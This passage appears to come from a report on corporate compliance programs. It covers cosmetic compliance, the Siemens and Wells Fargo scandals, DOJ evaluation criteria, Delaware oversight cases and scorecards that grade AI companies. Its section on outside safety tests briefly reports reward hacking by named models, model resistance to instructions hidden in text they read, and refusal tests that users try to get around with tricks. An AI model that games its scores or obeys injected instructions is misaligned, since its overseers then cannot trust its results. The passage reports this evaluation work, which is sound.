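Prosecutors also give credit for compliance programs, and this credit can be worth more because it can help a company avoid charges. In 1999 Eric Holder, then Deputy Attorney General, told federal prosecutors to weigh the existence and adequacy of a company's program when deciding whether to charge it. The Environmental Protection Agency had adopted a similar policy for its own penalties in 1995. Companies responded to these incentives. In a 2000 survey of corporate ethics officers, 53% said the guidelines had had a lot of influence on their company's commitment to ethics. The number of compliance officers in the United States rose from 198,000 in 2011 to 291,000 in 2021, though this official count also includes people who check licences and contracts.

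Federal judges sentenced 4,946 organisations between 1992 and 2021 and reduced the score of only 11 of them for having an effective program. Of the total, 89.6% had no program, and Grilli and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed to the prosecutions. These figures do not show that programs prevent crime, because about 70% of the organisations had fewer than 50 employees, and firms that small often have no formal program. Large companies usually have one and can use it to negotiate a settlement, so they seldom reach sentencing. Companies therefore get credit for their programs mostly in private negotiations, where outsiders cannot see how much weight prosecutors gave the program or how closely they examined it.

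### Cosmetic compliance

The law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that this system rewards appearances. The guidelines call for a written code of conduct, training, monitoring and auditing, a channel for reporting violations without fear of reprisal, and a senior person in charge. Any company can copy these features, and a court has great difficulty judging, especially after an offence, whether they had any effect. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore adopt them to lower its liability and carry on as before. It may do so because penalties are low, detection is patchy, or its managers enjoy the gains while its shareholders pay the fines.

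Krawiec argued that even a company whose managers set a good example and whose pay system does not reward lawbreaking may have to buy the visible features, because in any large company some employee will eventually commit an offence, and the penalty is harsher without those features. Lawyers and consultants sell the features and also advise companies on what the law requires, so they have an interest in interpreting it strictly. Some people in the industry called the 1991 guidelines "The Ethics Consultants Full Employment Act".

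Her best evidence that courts accept the appearance of compliance comes from employment law. In 1998 the US Supreme Court gave employers a defence against some claims of harassment by supervisors. To use it, the employer must show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures it offered. The Court never said that a written policy would be enough by itself, but several lower courts treated a policy and a complaint procedure as sufficient proof of reasonable care. In 2002 a federal appeals court upheld the defence for an employer that had a policy, a procedure that the plaintiff had not used, and a two-hour training session.

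Krawiec accepts that most managers are probably sincere about obeying the law and that many use their compliance programs to that end. She objects to the weight the law gives to programs that nobody has shown to work.

Other scholars defend the credit because a company without it may be better off not looking for crime. Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman's *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) points out that monitoring lowers a company's expected fines by deterring some offences, but raises them by uncovering others that the authorities would have missed. Suppose employees commit ten offences a year, the authorities learn of one in ten, and each one they learn of costs the company $10 million. Expected fines are $10 million a year. If a serious program cuts the offences to six but raises the share the authorities learn of to three in ten, expected fines rise to $18 million. A 60% credit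 reduces them to $7.2 million, so the program pays for itself as long as it costs less than $2.8 million a year.

The same figures also support Krawiec. A company that copies the features and changes nothing still has ten offences, of which the authorities learn of one, and with the credit it expects to pay only $4 million. If prosecutors recognise such a program and refuse the credit with probability q, the expected fines in millions of dollars are

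10q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 6q.

If the serious program costs $1 million to run, its total cost to the company is $8.2 million, and it is the cheaper choice only if q is above 0.7. These invented figures illustrate the dispute. Both sides accept that credit changes what companies do, but they disagree about how often prosecutors and judges can tell a real program from an imitation. Two large scandals show how hard that can be from the documents alone.

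### Siemens

In December 2008 the German engineering company Siemens pleaded guilty in the United States to breaking the accounting and internal-control rules of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans bribing foreign officials. Its settlements with US and German authorities totaled about $1.6 billion. The US Securities and Exchange Commission counted at least 4,283 bribes, worth about $1.4 billion, that Siemens paid between 2001 and 2007.

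Siemens had a compliance program throughout those years. It included a code of conduct that forbade bribery, an anti-corruption clause for contracts with the outside agents who helped the company win business, and a corporate compliance office. According to the US Justice Department's charges, the office was short of resources and had conflicting duties, since its staff had to defend the company against prosecutions as well as prevent and punish misconduct inside it.

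The staff who paid the bribes had a system for getting around these rules. Employees could collect up to €1 million at a time from internal cash desks. Managers sometimes signed approvals on removable sticky notes so they could remove the signatures later. Much of the other money went through consultants who did little or no consulting.

Siemens rewarded its managers for winning contracts in markets where many of them thought they had to pay bribes to compete. German companies could even deduct foreign bribes from their taxes until 1999. Reinhard Siekaczek, who managed the bribery budget of a telecommunications unit, later told reporters that he and his colleagues had paid bribes to keep the unit alive and protect jobs. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that the company's culture tolerated bribery and even rewarded it at the highest levels.

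In the autumn of 2003 KPMG, Siemens's outside auditor, found that Siemens employees had carried €4.12 million in cash to Nigeria. A compliance lawyer investigated for one day. His report warned of numerous possible violations of law and said the employees had admitted this was not an isolated event. The chief financial officer received the report in November 2003. According to the Commission, nobody was disciplined, nobody investigated further, and neither the full managing board nor the audit committee saw the report. The payments continued until German police raided the company's offices in November 2006.

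After the raid, Siemens replaced most of its top management, hired hundreds of compliance staff and began tying part of its senior managers' bonuses to compliance. The sentencing guidelines called for a criminal fine of between $1.35 billion and $2.7 billion, but the Justice Department recommended $450 million, citing the company's exceptional cooperation and its repairs to its compliance program. Defenders of credit can fairly cite this result, because the promise of a smaller fine helped bring about controls that Siemens had lacked. It is weaker evidence that credit prevents crime, since Siemens made the changes only after the raid.

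### Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo put far more effort into enforcing its rules than Siemens had. In September 2016 it agreed to pay $185 million because branch employees had opened accounts and ordered credit cards that customers had not asked for. The bank later estimated that up to 3.5 million accounts might have been unauthorised. In 2020 it paid another $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations.

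Wells Fargo's compliance program included a code of ethics, training that told staff not to open accounts without a customer's consent, a confidential ethics line, a team that monitored sales quality, and investigators for suspicious cases. The bank also dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years for improper sales practices. By most outward signs, it was enforcing its rules.

Meanwhile, the bank rewarded its branches for the number of products they sold. It aimed to sell each household as many accounts, cards and loans as possible, and it published the average number per household for investors. Managers ranked branches and districts against each other, sometimes daily, and employees who missed their targets risked their jobs. The bank's independent directors reported in April 2017, after a six-month investigation, that senior managers referred to "50/50 plans", meaning that they expected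 only half of the regions to reach the targets. Opening an account that the customer would never use counted toward an employee's target and raised the number that investors saw. In terms of Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, the bank paid bonuses for the task it could count and relied on training to encourage honest dealing.

Managers at Wells Fargo received warnings for more than a decade that employees were cheating to meet sales goals. In 2004 an internal investigator reported that cases of what the bank called sales gaming had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. The investigator attributed the cheating to employees' fear of losing their jobs and recommended lowering or abolishing the goals. In 2010 the bank's federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, asked a senior executive about 700 whistleblower complaints. The regulator admitted in 2017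 that it had not followed up properly. The *Los Angeles Times* described the sales pressure in branches in December 2013. Some employees said the bank had fired them after they called its ethics line.

The bank's managers also misread their own enforcement figures. John Stumpf, the chief executive, was reassured that the bank dismissed only about 1% of its branch staff each year for these practices, since this seemed to mean that the other 99% behaved well. But the dismissal rate was a poor measure of how many employees were offenders, because it depended on how hard the bank looked. The regulator later alleged that the monitoring team had singled out only the most extreme fraction of 1% of employees on its warning signs. The directors said that they had learned the total of 5,300 dismissals only from the 2016 settlement.

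The training was accurate, the investigations were real, and the bank had begun to lower its sales goals before the settlement. It would therefore be too simple to call this a paper program, one that exists in documents but does not govern conduct. But the program dealt with employees one at a time and had no power over the sales targets that kept leading more of them to break the rules. The head of the retail bank set those targets, and the risk officer who should have challenged them reported to her.

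### The Justice Department's three questions

In 2003 the U.S. Department of Justice revised its charging principles, partly to ensure that a company's safeguards were "truly effective rather than mere paper programs". It did not publish a detailed list of criteria until February 2017. The National Law Review's *DOJ Releases Detailed Criteria Evaluating Compliance Programs* suggested that the list might reflect the methods of Hui Chen, a compliance specialist whom the department's Criminal Division had hired in 2015. The department has since revised the list several times. The main additions in the September 2024 version concerned artificial intelligence, data use, the resources of compliance staff and whistleblower protection, according to Covington's *DOJ Updates Guidance for Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024).

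Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), prosecutors ask whether a program is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith with enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. They assess the program both at the time of the offence and at the time of the charging decision. The detailed topics are not meant as a checklist or formula, because companies differ in size and in the crimes their staff are likely to commit.

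To judge a program's design, prosecutors start with the company's own analysis of its risks. They ask how it identified the kinds of misconduct most likely in its business, and whether it spends more effort on riskier transactions. They compare its policies, training and reporting channels with that analysis. They may ask whether staff can search the policies and whether the company tracks which ones they look up. They ask whether it tests that employees know about the hotline and feel comfortable using it, and whether it periodically tests that the hotline works, for example by following one report from start to finish. If a company hires agents abroad, prosecutors also ask whether it checks that the agents do the work it pays them for, which Siemens did not do.

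To judge good faith and resources, prosecutors look at what happens when compliance conflicts with business. They ask whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because of compliance concerns, and whether and why it has refused its compliance staff's requests for resources. They compare the compliance department's pay, rank and access to decision-makers with those of other departments, and its technology with the tools the company uses to find new business. They ask whether staff can meet commercial targets lawfully, a question that would have directly exposed the problem at Wells Fargo. They also ask how much pay the company has actually withheld or recovered from executives who broke the rules.

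To judge whether a program works in practice, prosecutors ask how the misconduct was discovered, whether earlier audits or complaints had pointed to it, and what the company did about them. They also ask for an honest analysis of the root cause, the changes that followed, and evidence that the company tests its controls. An offence does not by itself prove that the program failed, because no program can prevent every crime. If the program detected the offence in time for the company to correct and report it, prosecutors should count this strongly in its favour. Outsiders could ask an AI company the same questions.

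A company can prepare good answers to some of these questions much more easily than to others. A consultant can write a risk assessment or a hotline policy in a few weeks. A record of cancelled deals, refused bonuses and investigations that reached senior managers takes years to build, and other people, such as the customer who lost the deal, can often confirm it. Prosecutors can also compel a company to hand over internal messages and can question its employees under threat of punishment, while journalists and investors who ask the same questions must rely on the company's answers.

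In March 2026 the Department of Justice issued its first enforcement policy covering all corporate criminal cases except antitrust (DLA Piper, *DOJ announces its first Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, 2026). Companies that voluntarily disclose misconduct, cooperate and repair the damage will not be prosecuted unless certain aggravating circumstances apply, according to Manatt's *DOJ’s First‑Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy*. The department still expects companies to analyse root causes and run effective compliance programs suited to their risks (Paul, Weiss, *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*). Improvements to a program also affect the size of the fine and whether the company must accept an independent monitor, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

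The largest reward goes to a company that reports its own offence. A self-report is harder to fake than a compliance program because the company has to hand over evidence against itself. The reward also weakens the reason Arlen and Kraakman described for companies not to look for crime. But a company with a poor program may never learn of an offence it could have reported.

### What training records measure

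In *Why Compliance Programs Fail—and How to Fix Them* (2018), Hui Chen, who left the Justice Department in 2017, and Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, criticised how companies assess their programs. They cited a survey in which only about 70% of companies tried to measure whether their programs were effective, and only a third of these were confident that they used the right measures. A popular measure was the share of employees who had completed their compliance training.

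Chen and Soltes object that a completion rate measures how many people finished a course, not whether they learned anything or changed their behavior. A company can raise the rate to 100% by sending reminders and making the course easy to click through. The overall rate also hides who is missing. If 97% of staff have completed a course on bribery, the other 3% may include the sales managers who deal with foreign ministries. In the terms used for AI indicators, training is a process, but its completion rate is closer to a document because it records that the training took place, not what effect it had.

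They recommend starting from the purpose of each part of a program and choosing a measure that would change if that part achieved its purpose. For example, a company that wants its sales staff to stop giving expensive presents to officials can test what staff know before and after a training course. Better, it can train some offices a few months before others and compare the presents in their expense claims, or how often staff ask the compliance department for advice. If everybody completes the course but the expense claims don't change, the course has failed.

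Better measures can also be gamed. Managers who know that the company will compare expense claims may pay for presents another way, much as Siemens staff used the cash desks. The company can guard against this by combining several records kept by different people and by not tying a bonus to any one of them. In its 2024 guidance, the Justice Department similarly tells prosecutors to ask whether the company has evaluated the effect of training on employees' behaviour or operations.

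### Do programs reduce violations?

Early research gave little support to the assumption behind the credit. M. Cash Mathews (1987) compared the codes of conduct of 485 corporations with the civil and administrative actions that four federal agencies took against them from 1973 to 1980, and found little relationship. Companies whose codes mentioned protecting the firm's reputation had more violations than others. Mathews suggested that executives of law-abiding companies may feel less need to persuade others of their good name.

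In *Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality*, Marie McKendall, Beverly DeMarr and Catherine Jones-Rikkers (2002) followed companies over time and compared their violations of workplace safety law with nearly every program feature recommended in the sentencing guidelines, apart from having a specific person in charge. According to Krawiec, the programs had no effect on the number of violations. The only robust result was that companies with more of the features had more wilful and repeated violations, the kinds in which managers are most likely to be involved. They speculated that some companies might be using their programs to hide management's part in these offences or reduce the penalty.

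That interpretation goes beyond the data. The same correlation could arise because companies build programs after inspectors catch them, or because companies in dangerous industries have more need of one. Inspectors also record only the violations they find. The study is good evidence that the listed features don't have a large protective effect, but much weaker evidence of concealment.

Mark Schwartz (2001) found similar evidence in long interviews with 57 employees of four large Canadian companies. They could name almost no occasions when their company's code had changed what they did, and some had never consulted it.

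Christine Parker and Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen (2009) reached a more favourable result in *Corporate Compliance Systems*. They surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about how they dealt with competition and consumer protection law. Businesses with more elements of a formal compliance system also reported managing compliance better in practice, for instance in how they handled problems as they came up. But the formal system explained only part of the difference, as the business's resources and its managers' commitment also mattered. The survey measured how businesses managed compliance, not how often they broke the law. It also relied on their own answers, and managers who had just listed many policies may have been inclined to describe their practice generously.

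More recent studies use records that the companies do not control, or look at one feature at a time. *Can Ethics Be Taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) uses a 2010 change to the American qualifying exam for investment advisers, which reduced the share of questions on rules and ethics and added technical ones. Among advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year, those who had passed the earlier exam were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct later. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between companies, because the advisers did not choose the exam's content and their misconduct appears in public disciplinary records. Candidates had to pass the exam to work in the profession, and it is far more demanding than a yearly online course, so the finding supports Chen and Soltes's view that the content of training matters.

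For *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) contacted the reporting hotlines of nearly 250 companies with questions about possible misconduct and found that about a fifth had obstacles that would hinder someone trying to make a report. Any company in that fifth could truthfully state in its annual report that it had a hotline. The method is cheap, and outsiders can use it without the company's permission, which is rare for a check on how a compliance program works in practice.

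Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied more than a million internal reports from companies that used the same hotline provider. They found that a higher volume of reports was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over the following three years. The correlation does not prove that reporting prevented the lawsuits, since well-run companies may have both more reports and fewer lawsuits. But many reports can be a sign that employees trust the hotline, and a company that boasts of receiving few may have employees who are afraid to use it.

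Together, the studies do not justify giving a company much credit for having the standard features of a compliance program. They do support some parts of some programs, particularly training that people must pass and reporting channels that they use. Nobody has yet compared similar companies with and without a complete program rigorously enough to show whether complete programs work, and companies are unlikely to agree to such a trial.

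### Oversight on paper in the Delaware courts

Judges in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, face a related problem when shareholders sue directors for failing to supervise a company. The Delaware Court of Chancery held in *Caremark* (1996) that directors must make sure in good faith that the company has an adequate system for bringing information to them. The state's Supreme Court later explained that directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up such a system, or set one up and then consciously ignored it. Shareholders have to show bad faith, which is so hard that for two decades judges dismissed most of these cases before the shareholders could gather full evidence.

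*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. In 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. When shareholders sued, the directors asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the company had food safety manuals, that government inspectors visited its plants, and that managers reported to the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. It held that complying with food regulations did not show that the directors had their own system for monitoring safety, the most important legal risk for a company that made only ice cream.

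The court based this conclusion largely on what was missing from the board's records. No board committee dealt with food safety, no rule required managers to report on it, and the board had no regular schedule for discussing it. Tests had found listeria in the company's plants for several years before the outbreak, but the minutes contained no sign that anyone had told the directors. Under Delaware law, shareholders can demand a company's minutes and other board papers before they sue, and judges may infer that a discussion missing from the minutes did not take place. A company cannot easily fabricate such records after a disaster.

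In September 2021 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019 and killed 346 people. The judge, Morgan Zurn, had to accept the shareholders' well-founded allegations as true at that stage of the case. They alleged that Boeing's audit committee concentrated on financial risks and that no committee was responsible for aircraft safety. They also alleged that the board did not discuss safety regularly and that employees' safety complaints had no set route to reach it. Managers mentioned safety to the board at their own discretion, mostly in connection with production schedules and the company's reputation. Zurn found that the shareholders had also adequately alleged that directors knew this was not enough, partly because a director had publicly described more active oversight than the records supported. The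 case never went to trial, because the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

Boeing's board set up a committee on aerospace safety in 2019, after two 737 MAX crashes. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of another 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the four bolts that held it in place. The following month an expert review convened by the US aviation regulator reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior management and other staff on safety culture. One accident does not prove that the committee was cosmetic, just as one crime does not prove that a compliance program is, and a committee may need years to affect work on a factory floor. But investors could see the new committee immediately, and they had no comparable way to see whether the factory had changed.

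Once a board has a reporting system, Delaware judges seldom examine how well it works. In 2020 the software company SolarWinds disclosed that hackers had inserted malicious code into an update that thousands of its customers installed. The company's board had given two committees responsibility for cybersecurity. Shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed the subject once in the 26 months before the disclosure. The Court of Chancery dismissed their suit in 2022 because a poor reporting system was not enough to show that the directors had acted in bad faith.

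## Scorecards that grade AI companies

Internal messages and board minutes mostly become public through prosecutions and lawsuits, after the damage is done. People who want to judge an AI company earlier can use scorecards. These work much like ESG ratings, except that most are published for free by non-profits and academics. The most widely reported is probably the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI.

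The Future of Life Institute published the first edition in 2024. In early December 2026, the latest edition listed on its home page was still the fourth, from Summer 2026.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Risk Assessment covers the tests a company runs on its models. Current Harms covers how its released models behave and what damage they have done. Safety Frameworks covers its published policy on dangerous capabilities, and Existential Safety covers its plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Governance and Accountability includes its legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers, and Information Sharing covers what it tells governments and the public.

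The Institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026. They also sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the evidence, each in the domains they knew best. Most are academics, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell. One, Sneha Revanur, heads a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and a company's stance on such regulation is one of the indicators.

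Reviewers read the evidence on all the indicators in a domain, decide for themselves how much each one matters, and give the company a single grade for the domain, from A to F. The grading sheets describe what each grade requires, so reviewers judge companies against a standard rather than against each other. The Institute converts the grades into points, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts about 0.3. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the total. It does not publish individual reviewers' grades.

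Reviewers decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, so a company cannot calculate what an indicator is worth. This makes the index harder to game than a formula with published weights, but a company can still make a rough estimate. If reviewers weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, each of the ten in Information Sharing would count for 1/60 of the total, and each of the four in Safety Frameworks for 1/24. Raising one indicator from F to A would then add less than 0.07 points in Information Sharing, 0.11 in Risk Assessment, which has six indicators, and 0.17 in Safety Frameworks. On these assumptions, the indicator for one part of a safety framework counts 1.5 times as much as the indicator for controlled experiments on whether a model helps people cause harm.

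This discretion prevents outsiders from telling whether a grade changed because the company changed or because a reviewer's emphasis did. The table lists the overall results beside those in the Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
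| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) |

The letters exaggerate some changes. OpenAI lost only 0.03 points but dropped from C+ to C, because the Institute apparently rounds each score down to the nearest letter. (One passage of the 2026 report still gives it a C+.)

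Seven of the eight companies that appear in both editions lost points between them, although the three leaders lost very little. If companies were learning to game the index, their scores should rise gradually from one edition to the next. The domain grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) show that the same six companies fell in both Risk Assessment and Information Sharing, the domain where signatures and completed forms earn the most.

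The grades are not strictly comparable, because the Institute added a reviewer and two indicators, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use of their models. But the new indicators do not explain the falls well, since both belong to Current Harms, where four companies' grades rose and only Meta's and DeepSeek's fell.

Mistral, the French company that came last, told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets users download and modify its models, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly keep theirs on their own servers. The objection has some force for indicators that assume a company controls how people use its model, such as the one on whether customers can retrain it to remove its safeguards, but none for those on publishing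 a safety framework, which Mistral has not done.

### What it takes to raise an indicator

The 37 indicators differ a great deal in what a company has to do to score better on them. The table sorts them roughly by the easiest way to raise each score.

| What the company has to do | Indicators | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sign or endorse something | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI; the safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit; the October 2025 statement against building superintelligence | 3 |
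| Fill in a questionnaire | The Institute's own survey; the G7's reporting framework for AI developers | 2 |
| Publish or rewrite a document | The four parts of the safety framework; a strategy for existential risk; the openness and the quality of the whistleblowing policy; the standing instructions given to its models; a specification of how they should behave; its method for drawing out dangerous capabilities in tests | 10 |
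| Take a public position | Leaders' statements on extreme risks; lobbying on safety laws | 2 |
| Change its legal structure | Company structure and mandate | 1 |
| Test, do research or change a safeguard | Five kinds of testing; four outside safety benchmarks; protection against harmful retraining; watermarks; user privacy; monitoring of models inside the company; its own safety research; support for outside research | 15 |
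| Build up a record | Incidents and responses; reports of incidents to governments; military work; treatment of whistleblowers | 4 |

A company could therefore raise its score on 15 of the 37 indicators with a signature, a form or a document. If reviewers weighted the indicators in each domain equally, these 15 would make up about 44% of the total score. These steps can still have substance, since an accurate published account of a company's testing method is useful and a signature may commit the company to real work.

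The reviewers do not seem to have given companies much credit for signing commitments. Mistral has signed both the EU code and the Seoul commitments, under which companies promise to publish a safety framework, but it still got an F for Safety Frameworks and a D- for Information Sharing. One reviewer dismissed such signatures as "generic and used only as a reference", and the companies without a framework got at most a D-.

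Companies also pass up some points that look easy to earn. Signing the October 2025 statement would take a chief executive a minute, but it calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Only one of the nine companies' chief executives, Z.ai's, has signed it. Meta declined to sign the EU code. An indicator that looks easy to raise can still be hard to game when signing would contradict the company's business plan or expose it to a regulator.

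Two of these indicators reward companies for engaging with the Institute, which organised the superintelligence statement and runs the survey. A company's attitude to the Institute is a poor sign of how safely it works, though the survey does give outsiders information they would otherwise lack.

The web version of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) introduces its recommendations as ways for companies to improve their future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some fit that description. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, for example, could publish a whistleblowing policy within weeks. Others would be expensive or painful, such as the advice that xAI build a substantial safety team or that OpenAI stop its leadership from overriding its Safety Advisory Group. A company that wants a better grade with little effort can therefore follow only the easy recommendations. The list also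 helps companies that want to improve, and the Institute can't write advice that only those companies would follow.

### Claims that the Institute cannot check

The Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. Because companies decide what to disclose, the Institute often cannot tell whether a company has poor practices or says little about good ones. Anthropic, for example, said in the survey that it had implemented most parts of its safety framework. The grading sheet includes this answer, but reviewers have no means of confirming it.

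The Institute designed its indicators around what companies reveal, which also leaves gaps. The index does not grade how well a company protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because companies rarely disclose this. Protecting them is one of the most important practices, since anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The index misses this because it measures other things, as the injury rate did at Texas City, and not because anyone has gamed it.

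Some evidence does come from outside the companies. Four indicators are benchmarks run by Stanford University, the Center for AI Safety and other researchers, and news reports supply much of the evidence on harm. Newer scorecards rely entirely on outside tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, announced a safety index in December 2026 that combines four public tests with one of its own. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Measuring both prevents an obvious way of gaming a refusal test, which is to train the model to refuse nearly everything. The company's own test checks whether refusals hold when users try common tricks to get around them.

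The security company Gray Swan has launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One of them measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other Google models did best at resisting instructions that attackers had hidden in text the models were reading, so a single grade for Google would hide this difference. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, though it developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes models that the tracker covers.

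Companies cannot raise their scores on model tests by publishing a policy. But the testers see only the model, so they don't learn whether the company would delay a release after a bad result or how it guards the weights. A scorecard of companies needs evidence on such decisions, and most of that evidence comes from the companies.

### Whistleblowing policies

The index has three indicators on whistleblowing, which cover whether a company has published its policy, how good the policy is, and what has happened to employees who spoke up. Outsiders have good reason to care whether employees can speak up safely, because an engineer may be the first to notice that a company has ignored its own safety rules.

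The Institute rates the quality of each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, drawn mostly from international standards. The items include whether the policy protects former employees and whether the company acknowledges a report within seven days. They fall into five topics, and the overall score is the average of the five topic averages. Anthropic scored 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The other four companies scored 0.5 or 0.

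Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Google scored slightly higher than OpenAI even though outsiders cannot read its policy, because the Institute based Google's score on its survey answers. xAI's 1.0 is based on its answers to the previous survey. The Institute gives no points where it has no information, so a company can raise its score by answering the questions. The answers count as disclosure if they are true, but nobody outside the company can check them.

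Meta has published a harassment policy and described the rest of its rules in the survey. It got full marks for protecting employees who report violations of its safety framework, but 0 for whether its non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements leave people free to raise safety concerns. Meta was meanwhile enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook. An emergency arbitration ruling forbids her to promote her memoir or disparage the company, and she faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The reviewers gave Meta a D+ for Governance and Accountability and said this and other cases of suppressed dissent had lowered its grade.

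The zero lowered Meta's score only slightly, because the item is one of seven in its topic and the topic is one of five, so it counts for 1/35 of the quality score. Meta could raise its score from 4.7 to 5.0 by adding a sentence that exempts safety concerns from such agreements. That sentence would probably not help Wynn-Williams, whose memoir is about her years at Facebook, not AI safety.

Meta's score of 4.7 can be accurate despite its treatment of Wynn-Williams, because the policy governs reports that employees make internally or to the authorities, while the agreement restricts what a former employee may say in public. Nothing suggests that Meta wrote its policy to impress the Institute. But an employee deciding whether to report a safety problem will consider both the policy and how Meta treated Wynn-Williams, and the quality score reflects only the policy.

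The third indicator, which covers a company's actual record, is harder to improve by publishing a document, but it depends on what journalists and courts uncover. The Institute found no reported retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and reviewers disagreed about what this meant. Employees there may be content or too frightened to talk, or the press may cover those companies less. Large companies also attract accusations that turn out to be unfounded. Google's entries include a sales employee's claim of retaliation that a London tribunal judge dismissed.

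Figures on how companies handle whistleblower reports would help. The Institute gives its highest transparency level only to companies that publish information such as how many reports they receive and what they do about them. All nine companies scored 0 for measuring whether their whistleblowing systems work. Two of the Institute's three examples of openness about whistleblowing are Volkswagen and Siemens, both of which have had major corporate scandals. Outsiders could also test a reporting channel by contacting it with a question, as Soltes did with company hotlines.

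### Anthropic's grade and its pause pledge

Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C in Summer 2025 to C+ in Winter 2025 and B- in Summer 2026. Early in 2026 Anthropic weakened one of the strictest promises in its framework, a commitment to pause development on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. According to the reviewers, it now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". There are several possible explanations for why the grade still rose.

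Reviewers may have valued what Anthropic added. They judged its framework the most detailed of the nine companies' and praised its definitions, thresholds and threat analysis. They also credited it with outside reviews of its risk reports and of its compliance with its own procedures. The domain's four indicators cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the process. A pledge to pause is a small part of this, so a company could weaken its pledge and still raise its score. This explanation fits the reviewers' comments best.

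The grade rose from C to C+ before Anthropic weakened the pledge, so the revision doesn't explain that part of the rise. The Institute publishes only letter grades for each domain, so the later rise from C+ to B- could be tiny. If the Institute rounds down here as it does for the overall score, a C+ covers scores from 2.3 to just under 2.7, and a B- covers scores from 2.7 to just under 3.0. The average may then have risen by 0.01 or by almost 0.7.

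The panel also changed between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, when Robert Trager of Oxford University joined. If one of five reviewers in a domain was new and graded a full letter higher than the others, the average would rise by 0.2 points without any change at the company. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether this happened.

Another possibility is that Anthropic improved its document more than its practice. The grades for Risk Assessment, which covers the tests that companies have carried out, support this to some extent. Anthropic's grade there fell from B to C+ while its framework grade rose, and one reviewer noted that it had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". Anthropic's promise of outside review had earned it credit for its framework before the Risk Assessment reviewers could see much of that review in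 practice. But OpenAI's Risk Assessment grade also fell from B to C+, so the reviewers may just have become stricter. Anthropic also made its promise in 2026, which left little time for outside review to build a record by June.

There is no evidence that Anthropic wrote the additions to raise its grade. New laws in California and the EU also push companies towards fuller frameworks, and companies probably worry more about breaking the law than about a low grade. The reviewers criticised the retreat at length, and the Institute's first recommendation to Anthropic is to reverse it. But someone who sees only the letter grade would conclude that Anthropic's commitments had become stronger, because a single grade combines a lost promise with several new ones.

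### SaferAI's ratings

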